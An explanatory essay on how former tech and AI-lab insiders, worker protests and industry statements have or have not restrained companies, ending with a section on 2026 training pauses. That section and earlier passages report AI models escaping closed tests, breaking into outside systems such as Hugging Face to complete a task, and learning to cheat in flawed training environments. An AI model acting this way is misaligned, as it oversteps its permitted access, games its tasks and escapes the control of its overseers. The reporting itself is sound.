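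Australia went further in December 2025, when it required major platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who had never worked for a social media company, had much to do with that. Peter Malinauskas, the state premier who started the push, said his wife had read a book by Haidt and urged him to act. Haidt drew on the leaked Facebook research among many other sources, so his influence is hard to separate completely from that of company insiders.

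The size of someone's sacrifice was a poor predictor of their influence. Zhang lost her job and turned down severance, yet American politicians were less interested in her disclosures about Honduras and Azerbaijan than in Haugen's about teenage girls in the United States. Acton gave up far more money than either of them but produced no documents that a court could use.

### Apologies and the like count

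Executives who were still in charge also apologized. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said in April 2018 that she was "really sorry" for failing to protect people's data and promised firm action. At a Senate hearing in January 2024, Zuckerberg turned to families who blamed social media for harming their children and said he was sorry for everything they had been through.

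Like counts offer a fairly simple way to check what changed, because anyone with a teenager's account can see whether they appear under posts. Béjar told the Oakland jury that he considered them among the features "inherently unsafe for teenagers". According to ABC7 San Francisco, child development experts have noted that teenagers are more prone than adults to compare themselves with others, so products that reward popularity can harm them more.

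| Date | What happened | Did Instagram show teenagers like counts by default? |
|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | Rosenstein spoke of the like button's unintended consequences | Yes |
| 2019 | Instagram tested hiding counts on other people's posts | Not for users in the test |
| May 2021 | Instagram let all users choose to hide counts | Yes |
| January 2024 | Zuckerberg apologized to families | Yes |
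| August 2026 | Meta settled with the states | Meta agreed to hide them |

Instagram therefore had a working version of the change about seven years before agreeing to make it the default for teenagers. The 2021 option changed little of what most teenagers saw, because they had to find it and turn it on. Béjar made the same criticism of "Take a Break", a reminder that Instagram introduced in December 2021, the day before Mosseri testified to the Senate. He said it was "designed to fail" and compared it to an airbag that drivers had to switch on for every journey.

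Zuckerberg had responded differently to the criticism in October 2021, when he renamed the company Meta about three weeks after Haugen's Senate testimony. *Regressive Futuring* (Grybos, 2026) analysed his speech and found that he responded selectively to critics and gave only perfunctory attention to how anyone would govern the new technology he was promoting.

The two sides still describe the like-count term differently. The California Attorney General's Office calls it a ban on showing the numbers to users under 18, while Meta says teenagers will not see them "by default", which could allow some to turn them back on.

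Hiding the numbers may also help less than its supporters hope. In research Haugen leaked, Facebook staff reported that the earlier test had not improved teenagers' overall well-being. They still saw a reason to launch the feature, because parents and the press would take it as a sign that Instagram cared about its users.

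## What have alarmed AI researchers done?

Alarmed AI researchers have mostly warned about harm that hasn't happened yet, whereas Facebook's former executives mostly apologized for harm that already had. Only a few of the researchers have said they regret past work, and some quit while they were still building the technology. Most of the well-known ones kept working on AI in some way after they left, often as safety researchers, forecasters or auditors, and the companies went on building more capable models.

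### Two researchers who changed direction

Joseph Redmon was a graduate student at the University of Washington when he led the creation of YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a program that finds and labels objects in an image fast enough for live video. He gave the code away. He ended his 2018 report on the third version by asking what Google, Facebook and the military would do with such detectors, and noted that Google and the US Office of Naval Research were funding him. In February 2020 he announced on Twitter that he had stopped doing computer vision research. He said he loved the work, but the military uses and privacy concerns had become "impossible to ignore". He also said that for most of graduate school he had believed a myth that research is morally good whatever its subject.

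Few technologists have matched remorse with restraint so closely. Redmon was still early in his career when he gave up a field in which he was already famous. But his decision did not slow YOLO's development. Alexey Bochkovskiy, who had maintained his own copy of the software, released a fourth version with two colleagues about two months later, and other developers have produced many more. Redmon's restraint may also have been temporary. His name appears on the paper for OlmoEarth, a 2025 model from the Allen Institute for AI that interprets satellite images, so he seems to have returned to the field for a use he approves of.

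Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, changed his research without leaving AI. After ChatGPT appeared, he became afraid that people might lose control of such systems. He told the BBC in 2023 that he felt "lost" about his life's work, and that he would have put safety ahead of usefulness if he had known how quickly AI would advance. That year he also signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the largest models for six months, but none of the leading companies did so.

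Bengio then moved his research to AI safety and chaired an international scientific report on AI risks. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit with about $30 million in donations, to develop what he calls "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict events but have no goals of its own. Such a system could estimate how likely another AI's planned action is to cause harm, and block the action if the risk is too high.

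He gave up a successful line of research and the scientific leadership of Mila, the institute he founded, but he kept his professorship and had no frontier lab job to resign from. His move adds a well-known researcher to a small field but takes little from the companies, which had long since hired many people trained in the methods he helped develop.

### Hinton's two kinds of regret

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI (Fortune, 2026). He no longer thought general AI was decades away. He put the odds of AI causing a catastrophe at 10% to 20%.

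Hinton told *The New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work, but that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it otherwise. The excuse has some merit for his work in 2012, when he and two students won an image-recognition contest by so wide a margin that much of the field turned to neural networks. A Swiss group had won smaller contests with similar methods the year before. The excuse is weaker for the decades before that, when Hinton was one of a few researchers who kept working on an unfashionable idea. Without them, the same discoveries would probably have come later, and many worried researchers now say they want a delay of some years.

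Hinton has since clarified his regret. After winning a Nobel Prize in 2024, he distinguished the guilty regret of someone who knew an act was wrong from the regret of someone who would do the same again in the same circumstances but fears the result. He said he felt only the second kind, so he barely counts as remorseful, though newspapers often present him as the most remorseful figure in AI.

Hinton's departure from Google was a fairly mild form of restraint. He was 75, cited his age as one reason for leaving, and said Google had acted responsibly. Since then he has campaigned for regulation and given many interviews. Seven months after he left, Google released Gemini to compete with ChatGPT's most capable model.

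### The departures from OpenAI in 2024

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which researched how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders, according to Fortune (2025). He had also complained that his team struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of what the company had secured.

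Later that month, Leike joined Anthropic to do much the same work, so he was still working on the technology after leaving OpenAI. The move makes sense if he was troubled by OpenAI's priorities rather than the technology itself, since Anthropic gave more support to the research he thought necessary. But Anthropic also builds frontier models, and a respected safety researcher can make such a company more attractive to customers and recruits as well as making its models safer.

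Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, left after disputes over safety, though his public farewell was friendly. A month later he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only planned product is superintelligence. Anthropic's founders also left OpenAI and started their company in 2021. The Decoder, an AI news site, attributes their departure to concerns about safety. People who leave a laboratory because it is racing can therefore end up adding another competitor.

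Daniel Kokotajlo, who studied AI governance at OpenAI, quit in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly when AI became much more powerful. He had first raised his concerns internally. According to *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese commentary on why researchers are leaving, he later recalled that the leaders were good at listening and saying that they agreed, but then did nothing. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticize OpenAI, apparently at the risk of losing his vested shares, although he eventually kept them.

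Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts how AI may develop. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which companies automate their own research and may lose control of the resulting AI. His former job gave readers a reason to take the forecast seriously, so leaving may have increased his influence, at least outside the company.

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on whether it and the world were ready for more powerful AI, left that October because he wanted more independence. He later founded AVERI, which advocates outside audits of AI companies' safety practices, and told an interviewer that nobody should want companies to assess themselves.

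### Adverts, weapons and values

Steven Adler announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI after four years of work on safety. He called the race to build human-level AI a very risky gamble and said that no laboratory knew how to make such a system safe. He now writes about AI policy.

In a single week of February 2026, at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Brew, *One exit after another*, 2026), but their reasons had little in common. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, warned in a letter that "the world is in peril". He did not say exactly why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, though he wrote of "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He planned to move back to Britain, write and study poetry. Unlike Leike, he left the industry, but his letter gave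 colleagues and legislators nothing specific to act on.

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI's research staff after the company started to test adverts in ChatGPT, and set out a specific objection in an essay in *The New York Times*. People had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, and she feared that advertising based on such conversations could manipulate users in ways nobody yet understands. She compared OpenAI's course to Facebook's. She did not think all adverts were wrong, and she suggested other ways to pay for the service. Unlike the people who voiced regret about Facebook, Hitzig left while the product was changing, but OpenAI went ahead with the adverts.

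The other two were co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and neither gave safety as a reason. Press accounts of a "wave" of alarmed researchers can easily include such people by mistake, as can lists of safety staff who left. Fortune (2024) named John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, in an article about the loss of safety researchers, but he had said that a lack of support for safety research was not why he was leaving.

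Many AI researchers have told pollsters that they would resign, or threaten to, over autonomous weapons, but fewer have publicly resigned from frontier labs over military use than one might expect from those answers. The clearest case is Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI and resigned in March 2026 over its agreement with the Pentagon. She accepted that AI has a role in national security, but thought that surveillance of Americans without a judge's oversight and weapons that kill without human authorization had deserved more deliberation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees who were worried about such contracts that they might approve of one military operation and not another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that", The Decoder reports.

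### What Jacob Coxon said and gave up

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the expensive first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from a huge collection of text. His job was to make models more capable, whereas most of the people who had resigned earlier had worked on safety or policy.

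He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026). He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt they had to build superintelligence first because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He expected AI systems to soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). He also wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

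Disclosures from that summer supported some of this. OpenAI and Anthropic had each reported that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The claim about what AI researchers believe also fits a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. But the survey set no deadline, so it does not support the part about the end of the decade.

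Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared that it would, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners, and he thought its attitude to OpenAI and China sometimes amounted to "excessive paranoia". Axios called him a whistleblower, but he relied on his own judgement and what colleagues had told him, and did not release documents as Frances Haugen did at Facebook.

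Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. Anthropic was preparing a stock market listing that could value it at almost $2 trillion, so even a small grant might have been worth a great deal. He said he no longer had anything to gain from talking up Anthropic's valuation. However, he still owned shares in OpenAI, which could rise in value if investors believed AI would soon become immensely powerful. He had also earned a frontier lab salary for three years, so he probably wasn't risking poverty.

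Some critics questioned whether Coxon knew enough. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) records that the political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that anyone could reach so definite a conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Six weeks looks wrong, because Coxon said four months and other accounts have him joining in May. The figure also leaves out his years at OpenAI, where he could have learned roughly half of what he described.

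Jacob Coxon was still at school when he read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that AI could threaten human existence, according to *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026). A former colleague described him as a "normal researcher" who understood the risks about as well as his peers did. He had known about the danger for years, yet he joined Anthropic and worked on making models more powerful.

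Coxon had assumed that society would take AI seriously by the time superintelligence was close. Then he talked to Anthropic's head of research about the company's plans for the next year. As he recalled, some people there no longer expected governments to regulate AI in time, let alone reach an international agreement. He was also becoming frightened of the models he would soon be helping to train. Rotblat had left the Manhattan Project when his reason for joining lapsed. Coxon's decision looks rather similar, because he came to think that a condition he had been relying on would not be met.

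### What followed his resignation

*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a software developer's blog post, reports that the announcement had 169 million views within five days, about 28 times as many as Leike's. Neither company commented at first. Anthropic then told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, while OpenAI declined to comment to three news organizations. Several senior researchers at the two companies publicly agreed with much of what Coxon had said and stayed in their jobs.

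Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN on September 13 that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". In an essay published the day before, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he had shared Coxon's concern about AI systems that improve themselves. But Coxon did not think a private company should decide on its own to take such a step towards superintelligence, and he had suggested that a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under his plan, Anthropic would decide its own pace while outside evaluators watched.

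Within a day, the blogger concluded that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing", a harsh verdict to reach so soon. By early October Altman had backed the plan, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, and OpenAI had shelved the launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it failed the company's own safety tests. Cancelling a launch while preparing to sell shares to the public shows some collective restraint, but the failed tests are enough to explain the decision without any influence from Coxon. The delay was also short. By November OpenAI had released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, and the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis was testing it. OpenAI had also started training a much more powerful model on August 28, before Coxon resigned.

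Politicians quickly voiced concern. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the announcement "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, an independent, was already drafting a bill to pause AI development. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) reports that dozens of politicians in the United States and elsewhere called for new safety rules. When Coxon resigned, the US government had a framework for reviewing new models before release, but it was voluntary and unpublished. Two months later, *The Information* reported that the Trump administration was still refusing to release information about it.

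It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused. The models' escapes had already alarmed the industry, frontier lab employees had signed their July letter, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written two days before the resignation that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports. Coxon probably made the subject harder for chief executives to avoid, but there is much less sign that he changed their plans.

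Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, objected that the researcher had frightened people without telling them what to do. This is a little unfair, because the researcher had mentioned a temporary ban, but he had no campaign ready to turn the attention into pressure for one. He later described his plan in four steps. The first was that he didn't want to take part, the second was to resign, the third was to more or less tell everyone, and he had no idea what the fourth was.

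### David Robinson and the eight interviews

David Robinson left OpenAI less than a month after Coxon left Anthropic. He explained why in *The Atlantic*, criticizing a safety process he had helped run. In three and a half years at the company, he helped lead work on its framework for handling dangerous capabilities and was responsible for the safety reports on twelve major model releases.

Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", releasing products, finding the problems and fixing them. He thought this was no longer safe, and cited the company's failure to stop its own AI from going rogue during testing. He wanted laboratories to work more like nuclear power stations, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He wrote that his colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices, but were so busy moving from one launch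 to the next that they had little time to consider deeper changes.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was keeping its models from becoming more capable than it could safely manage. These measures address some of Robinson's complaints, but not his main one, about speed.

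On October 5, two days after Robinson's essay, *New York Magazine* published interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind in different years. Some feared losing control of AI. Others opposed cooperation with the military, or thought they could study unemployment and social change better from outside. According to 不懂经, they had known AI was dangerous when they joined, and some joined for that very reason, but they had lost trust in the companies and the people running them.

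Jeff Wu worked at OpenAI for six years, partly on the Superalignment team, then moved to Anthropic in 2024 and later left that too. He said that OpenAI emphasized the benefits of AI and so had to play down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic emphasized the risks but needed its employees to believe that its competitors were evil. In his view, the two companies had opposite reasons for building more powerful models. If he is right, researchers who change laboratories in search of better motives may find them but still do much the same work.

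Kokotajlo had often heard people at both companies reason that they would first gain power and credibility by building AI, then use them to win good regulation and make AI safer. He called this reasoning "moral debt". He objected that the risks came immediately, while the good deeds could always be postponed because there would always be a competitor to stay ahead of.

Pamela Mishkin, who had led OpenAI's economic research team, was more concerned about work. She thought the AI safety debate had focused on present harms such as bias and on human extinction, and had neglected the economic shocks in between. She expected a painful transition and wanted to ease it.

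The interviews also suggest that people who leave lose more than money. After Kokotajlo quit, a researcher told him that he was nothing now and asked who would protect him. Coxon said that staying in a laboratory was partly a way of coping with helplessness, because at least he could watch the next model being trained. People who leave lose their colleagues, access to computing power and knowledge of what is coming next, so they no longer have some of the evidence they would need to keep warning accurately.

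### Counting the people who left

Eleven of the people above resigned from a frontier lab and publicly explained or hinted at their reasons. The table leaves out Redmon and Bengio, who were not working at a frontier lab, and Mishkin, who spoke more about what needed study than about her former employer.

| Person | Left | Main reason given | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google, 2023 | Loss of control | Advocacy |
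| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, 2024 | Distrust of leaders | Founded a forecasting nonprofit |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, 2024 | Product decisions, which he thought came before safety | Safety research at Anthropic |
| Jeff Wu | OpenAI, 2024; later Anthropic | Distrust of leaders | Moved to a rival, then spoke publicly |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, 2024 | Wish for independence | Founded an auditing nonprofit |
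| Steven Adler | OpenAI, 2024 | Loss of control | Writing on AI policy |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, 2026 | Conflict with his values | Planned to write and study poetry |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, 2026 | Product decisions (adverts) | Proposed other ways to fund chatbots |
| Caitlin Kalinowski | OpenAI, 2026 | Military use | Said she would keep working on robotics |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, 2026 | Loss of control | Interviews |
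| David Robinson | OpenAI, 2026 | Product decisions (pace of launches) | Published proposals for safer laboratories |

By this rough classification, three people left mainly for fear of losing control of AI, three over product decisions, two because they distrusted the leaders and one over military use, while two fit none of these categories. The categories overlap, because somebody who fears losing control of AI will usually also think the company is launching products too fast. But a person's main reason for leaving affects what might have persuaded them to stay. OpenAI could have satisfied Hitzig by dropping the adverts, whereas Coxon wanted a slowdown across the industry, which Anthropic could not have delivered alone.

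Two of the eleven, Leike and Wu, went straight to another frontier lab. Only Coxon clearly gave up shares by leaving when he did, while Kokotajlo had been prepared to lose his. The public record does not show how much money most of the others gave up, so it is hard to say how many made the sacrifice required to count as personal restraint.

The work they left mostly continued, except for some of the work on safety. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team when Leike and Sutskever left and the team Brundage advised when he left, and it had reportedly disbanded its mission alignment team by the time Hitzig resigned, according to CNN's *AI researchers are sounding the alarm on their way out the door* (2026). When alarmed safety staff resign, safety work may suffer first. Coxon's departure removed someone who was making models more capable, which is closer to what a worried public might hope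 for, but a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can usually replace one pretraining researcher.

None of this shows what share of alarmed researchers leave. This list includes people because they warned the public, as does the list of Coxon and nine others in *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»* (Nikitas, 2026). Such lists miss anyone who left for the same reasons and said nothing, and there may be many such people. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that OpenAI had once had about 30 people working on the safety of human-level AI and that about 16 remained. If so, nearly half had left, and only a few of those had criticized the company in public. Some of the others who left may have been worried, and some may just have found a job they liked better.

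Calculating a rate would also require the number of people who were worried and stayed. The July letter gives a rough minimum, since more than 1,300 frontier lab employees signed it. Only two people in the table, Coxon and Robinson, resigned after it had that many signatures, or about 0.15% of 1,300. Including quiet departures would raise that percentage, and including worried employees who never signed would lower it.

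## When have protests by technology workers changed what companies do?

Researchers who resigned individually from frontier labs got a lot of attention, but the companies mostly carried on. Workers who objected as a group have sometimes had more effect. Google gave up a Pentagon contract in 2018 after thousands of its staff protested. Microsoft withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit in 2025 after a staff campaign, although a newspaper investigation probably did more to bring that about. Both companies changed particular contracts, and Google later dropped the broader promise it had made in 2018.

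Most of the people who signed the letters at Google and Microsoft had not worked on the projects they opposed, so they had little to feel remorse about. They were using voice, in Hirschman's sense of trying to change an organization rather than leave it, to get their employers to show restraint.

| Campaign | Main demand | Signers | Resignations or dismissals | Response | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
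| Google and Project Maven, 2018 | Cancel the contract and never build warfare technology | About 4,000 | About a dozen resigned | Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI weapons | Google dropped the promise in 2025 |
| Microsoft and the Israeli military, 2024–25 | End the contracts | Over 1,500 | Microsoft dismissed at least eight | Microsoft cut off some services to one unit | The unit planned to use another supplier |
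| Google and OpenAI staff on Pentagon terms, 2026 | Hold the same limits as Anthropic | Hundreds | One prominent resignation, from OpenAI | OpenAI signed a deal, then tightened its wording | Not yet clear |
| Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | US support for tools to control the pace of AI | Over 1,300 | None that signers tied to the statement | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it; President Trump rejected a slowdown | Not yet clear |

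### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to pick out people and objects in drone footage. Google's role became public in March 2018, and 3,000 employees signed a protest letter the next month, according to *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020). The number of signatories later reached about 4,000, nearly 5% of the staff of Google's parent company. They wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war" and wanted a policy that it would never build warfare technology. About a dozen people resigned.

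In June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract. A week later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons, and also surveillance that violated international norms. This was less than the signers had asked for, since Google worked on Maven until the contract ran out in 2019 and Pichai said the company would go on working with the military in other areas. In October 2018 Google also stopped bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, though it also lacked some of the security certifications the contract required.

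The Maven contract was small, reportedly worth at least $9 million, which made it easier for Google to give up. But emails that The Intercept obtained show that Google's executives had expected the work to grow to as much as $250 million a year.

The protest restrained Google but did not stop the technology, because the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. Palantir, a data analysis company, became a leading contractor and won a $480 million Maven contract in 2024.

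Google's promise about weapons and surveillance restrained it for less than seven years. By 2022 the company had won a share of a new Pentagon cloud contract, and in February 2025 it removed the promise from its principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and a colleague said that global competition in AI had intensified and that democracies should lead in AI. Objecting had also become riskier for staff. When workers held sit-ins in 2024 against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government, Google dismissed about 50 people and kept the contract.

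In August 2018, two months after the Maven decision, Google staff learned that the company was developing a censored search engine for China. Belfield quotes two anonymous employees who were already warning that fighting each new project in turn was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Google later abandoned the search engine too.

### Microsoft's Israeli contracts

In 2024 Microsoft workers started No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign named after the company's cloud service, to get Microsoft to end its contracts with the Israeli military and government. Over 1,500 employees signed the campaign's petition, less than 1% of the workforce. Campaigners also held a vigil and interrupted executives' speeches. Microsoft dismissed several of the campaigners.

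At first the campaign produced little except reviews. In May 2025 Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but admitted it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

On August 6, 2025, The Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service to store recordings of a huge number of phone calls by Palestinians. Microsoft opened a new inquiry nine days later. On September 25, its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had cut off some storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said the inquiry had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's account, and he thanked the paper for its reporting.

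The timing suggests that the press deserves most of the credit. Protests had gone on for more than a year without this result, and Microsoft acted within two months of the article. But the reporters relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents and sources inside the company, so some staff contributed in ways that can't be measured by counting petitioners. The campaigners also kept up the pressure that August by camping at the company's headquarters and occupying Smith's office. Microsoft dismissed four workers after those protests, about a month before it met some of their demands.

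Microsoft met only part of the protesting workers' demands, since it kept its other Israeli military contracts. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had quickly moved its data elsewhere and planned to store it with Amazon.

### What refusing the Pentagon cost Anthropic

Google and Microsoft gave up fairly little business. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 gives a better idea of what a company can lose through restraint, although its leaders made that decision and there is no sign that staff had to push them.

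Anthropic, which had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, wanted assurances that the military would not use its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for any lawful purpose and set a deadline in late February. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That label keeps a company's products out of defence work, and officials had intended it mainly for firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

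Hundreds of workers at Google and OpenAI signed a letter asking their own leaders to keep to the same two limits, and more than 30 later filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Belfield had written about workers bargaining with their own managers, but these workers were also defending a competitor.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's deadline. According to internal messages described in Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), Sam Altman had been telling employees he was trying to "save" Anthropic. After complaints from staff and customers, he conceded that the deal had looked opportunistic, and OpenAI added clearer wording against domestic surveillance. The objectors seem to have improved the terms of the deal but did not stop it.

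Anthropic told a court that the designation could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, because companies working for the Pentagon might stop buying from it. It also won some customers, and Claude topped Apple's American chart of free apps. Anthropic kept preparing its stock market listing during the dispute, so it could evidently afford to keep to its principles, but a small supplier dependent on defence contracts might not have survived.

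The courts have given Anthropic mixed results. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one version of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another version, made under a different law. The company requested a rehearing on October 13, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

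The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Nearly every AI developer has that ability, so if the ruling stands, other companies may hesitate to set limits that the Pentagon dislikes.

### Pacing the Frontier

On July 28, 2026, staff at several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the speed of the whole industry. It had 1,134 signers that day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and later passed 1,300. The signers worried that companies might soon automate AI research, so that AI systems would improve faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support joint work with other countries on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

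The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they named no danger sign that should trigger a slowdown. They also promised nothing about their own work, so a signer could keep training more powerful models without breaking their word. The physicists who signed the Strategic Defense Initiative pledge, by contrast, had promised to refuse its money.

The signers had a decent reason for asking so little. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, argues that people who disagree about whether AI should slow down can still agree that the world needs the means to slow it. The signers also thought competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. If so, individual promises might achieve very little. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose criticism thezvi reprints, thought the wording was much too soft. He wrote that a bridge would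 close immediately if experts had comparable doubts about it.

It is also debatable whether this was a protest. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* lists Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, as another signatory. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, so their staff had little reason to fear retaliation for signing. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

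Even so, most of their colleagues did not sign. By the first evening, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind, according to a count cited by thezvi that uses staff totals from LinkedIn. Across the three companies, about 4% had signed, close to the share of Google's workforce that signed the Maven letter. The Maven signers' 4% or 5% is more impressive because they were asking for something their managers did not want. The low figures in 2026 do not show that the other employees disagreed, since people had had only hours to sign and many may never have seen the statement.

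The US government has done little of what the signers asked. At the end of July, Altman said he had discussed pacing with White House officials. He wanted the government, not any one company, to hold the tools and make the decisions, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk called for a slowdown in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and Trump rejected their call two days after they made it. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. In NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), he calls the warnings exaggerated and blames "negative forces". Congress was divided and had passed nothing, and Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thought major legislation unlikely before a serious incident.

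Later that month, Trump agreed with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. This is the closest thing so far to the international effort the signers wanted. However, Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that Trump added that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and the signers had mainly asked for the ability to brake.

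### Why did OpenAI and Anthropic pause?

Both companies paused some training that summer. The best-known pauses became public in the weeks after the statement, but that timing alone does not show that staff persuaded the companies.

Most of the work they paused was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well. The model often trains in simulated environments where it can run code or use other tools.

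| Company and date | What it stopped | For how long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to the environments it used to train its main models | About a month | Flawed tasks were teaching models to cheat |
| OpenAI, announced August 18 | Reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release | Two weeks | A cyberattack by its own models, and a new model's hacking ability |
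| OpenAI, announced August 18 | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on August 21 | The same |
| Anthropic, announced August 31 | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, and longer for some | Its models had gained unauthorized access to real computers |
| OpenAI, late September | Training of its latest models | Until it had added safeguards | Its agents had acted unexpectedly on government websites |

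In the July cyberattack, two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find material that would help them complete the test. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems. It also had early evidence that another model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Forlini notes in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that OpenAI's own safety policy had committed it to pausing development at that point.

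Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access in a different way, because outside testers had left an internet connection open by mistake or provided one on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company stopped its higher-risk training while it built software to detect and block escape attempts. The company also suspended tests of its unreleased models' hacking skills.

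Security incidents explain these pauses much better than staff pressure. OpenAI had begun restricting its models before the statement came out, and the signers had not asked for a pause. Anthropic's April freeze came before both the statement and the July incidents. During the freeze, staff found problems in more than 10% of the training environments. The incidents probably also explain much of the support for the statement, which appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack. If so, the statement and the pauses are associated largely because the same events had alarmed employees and managers.

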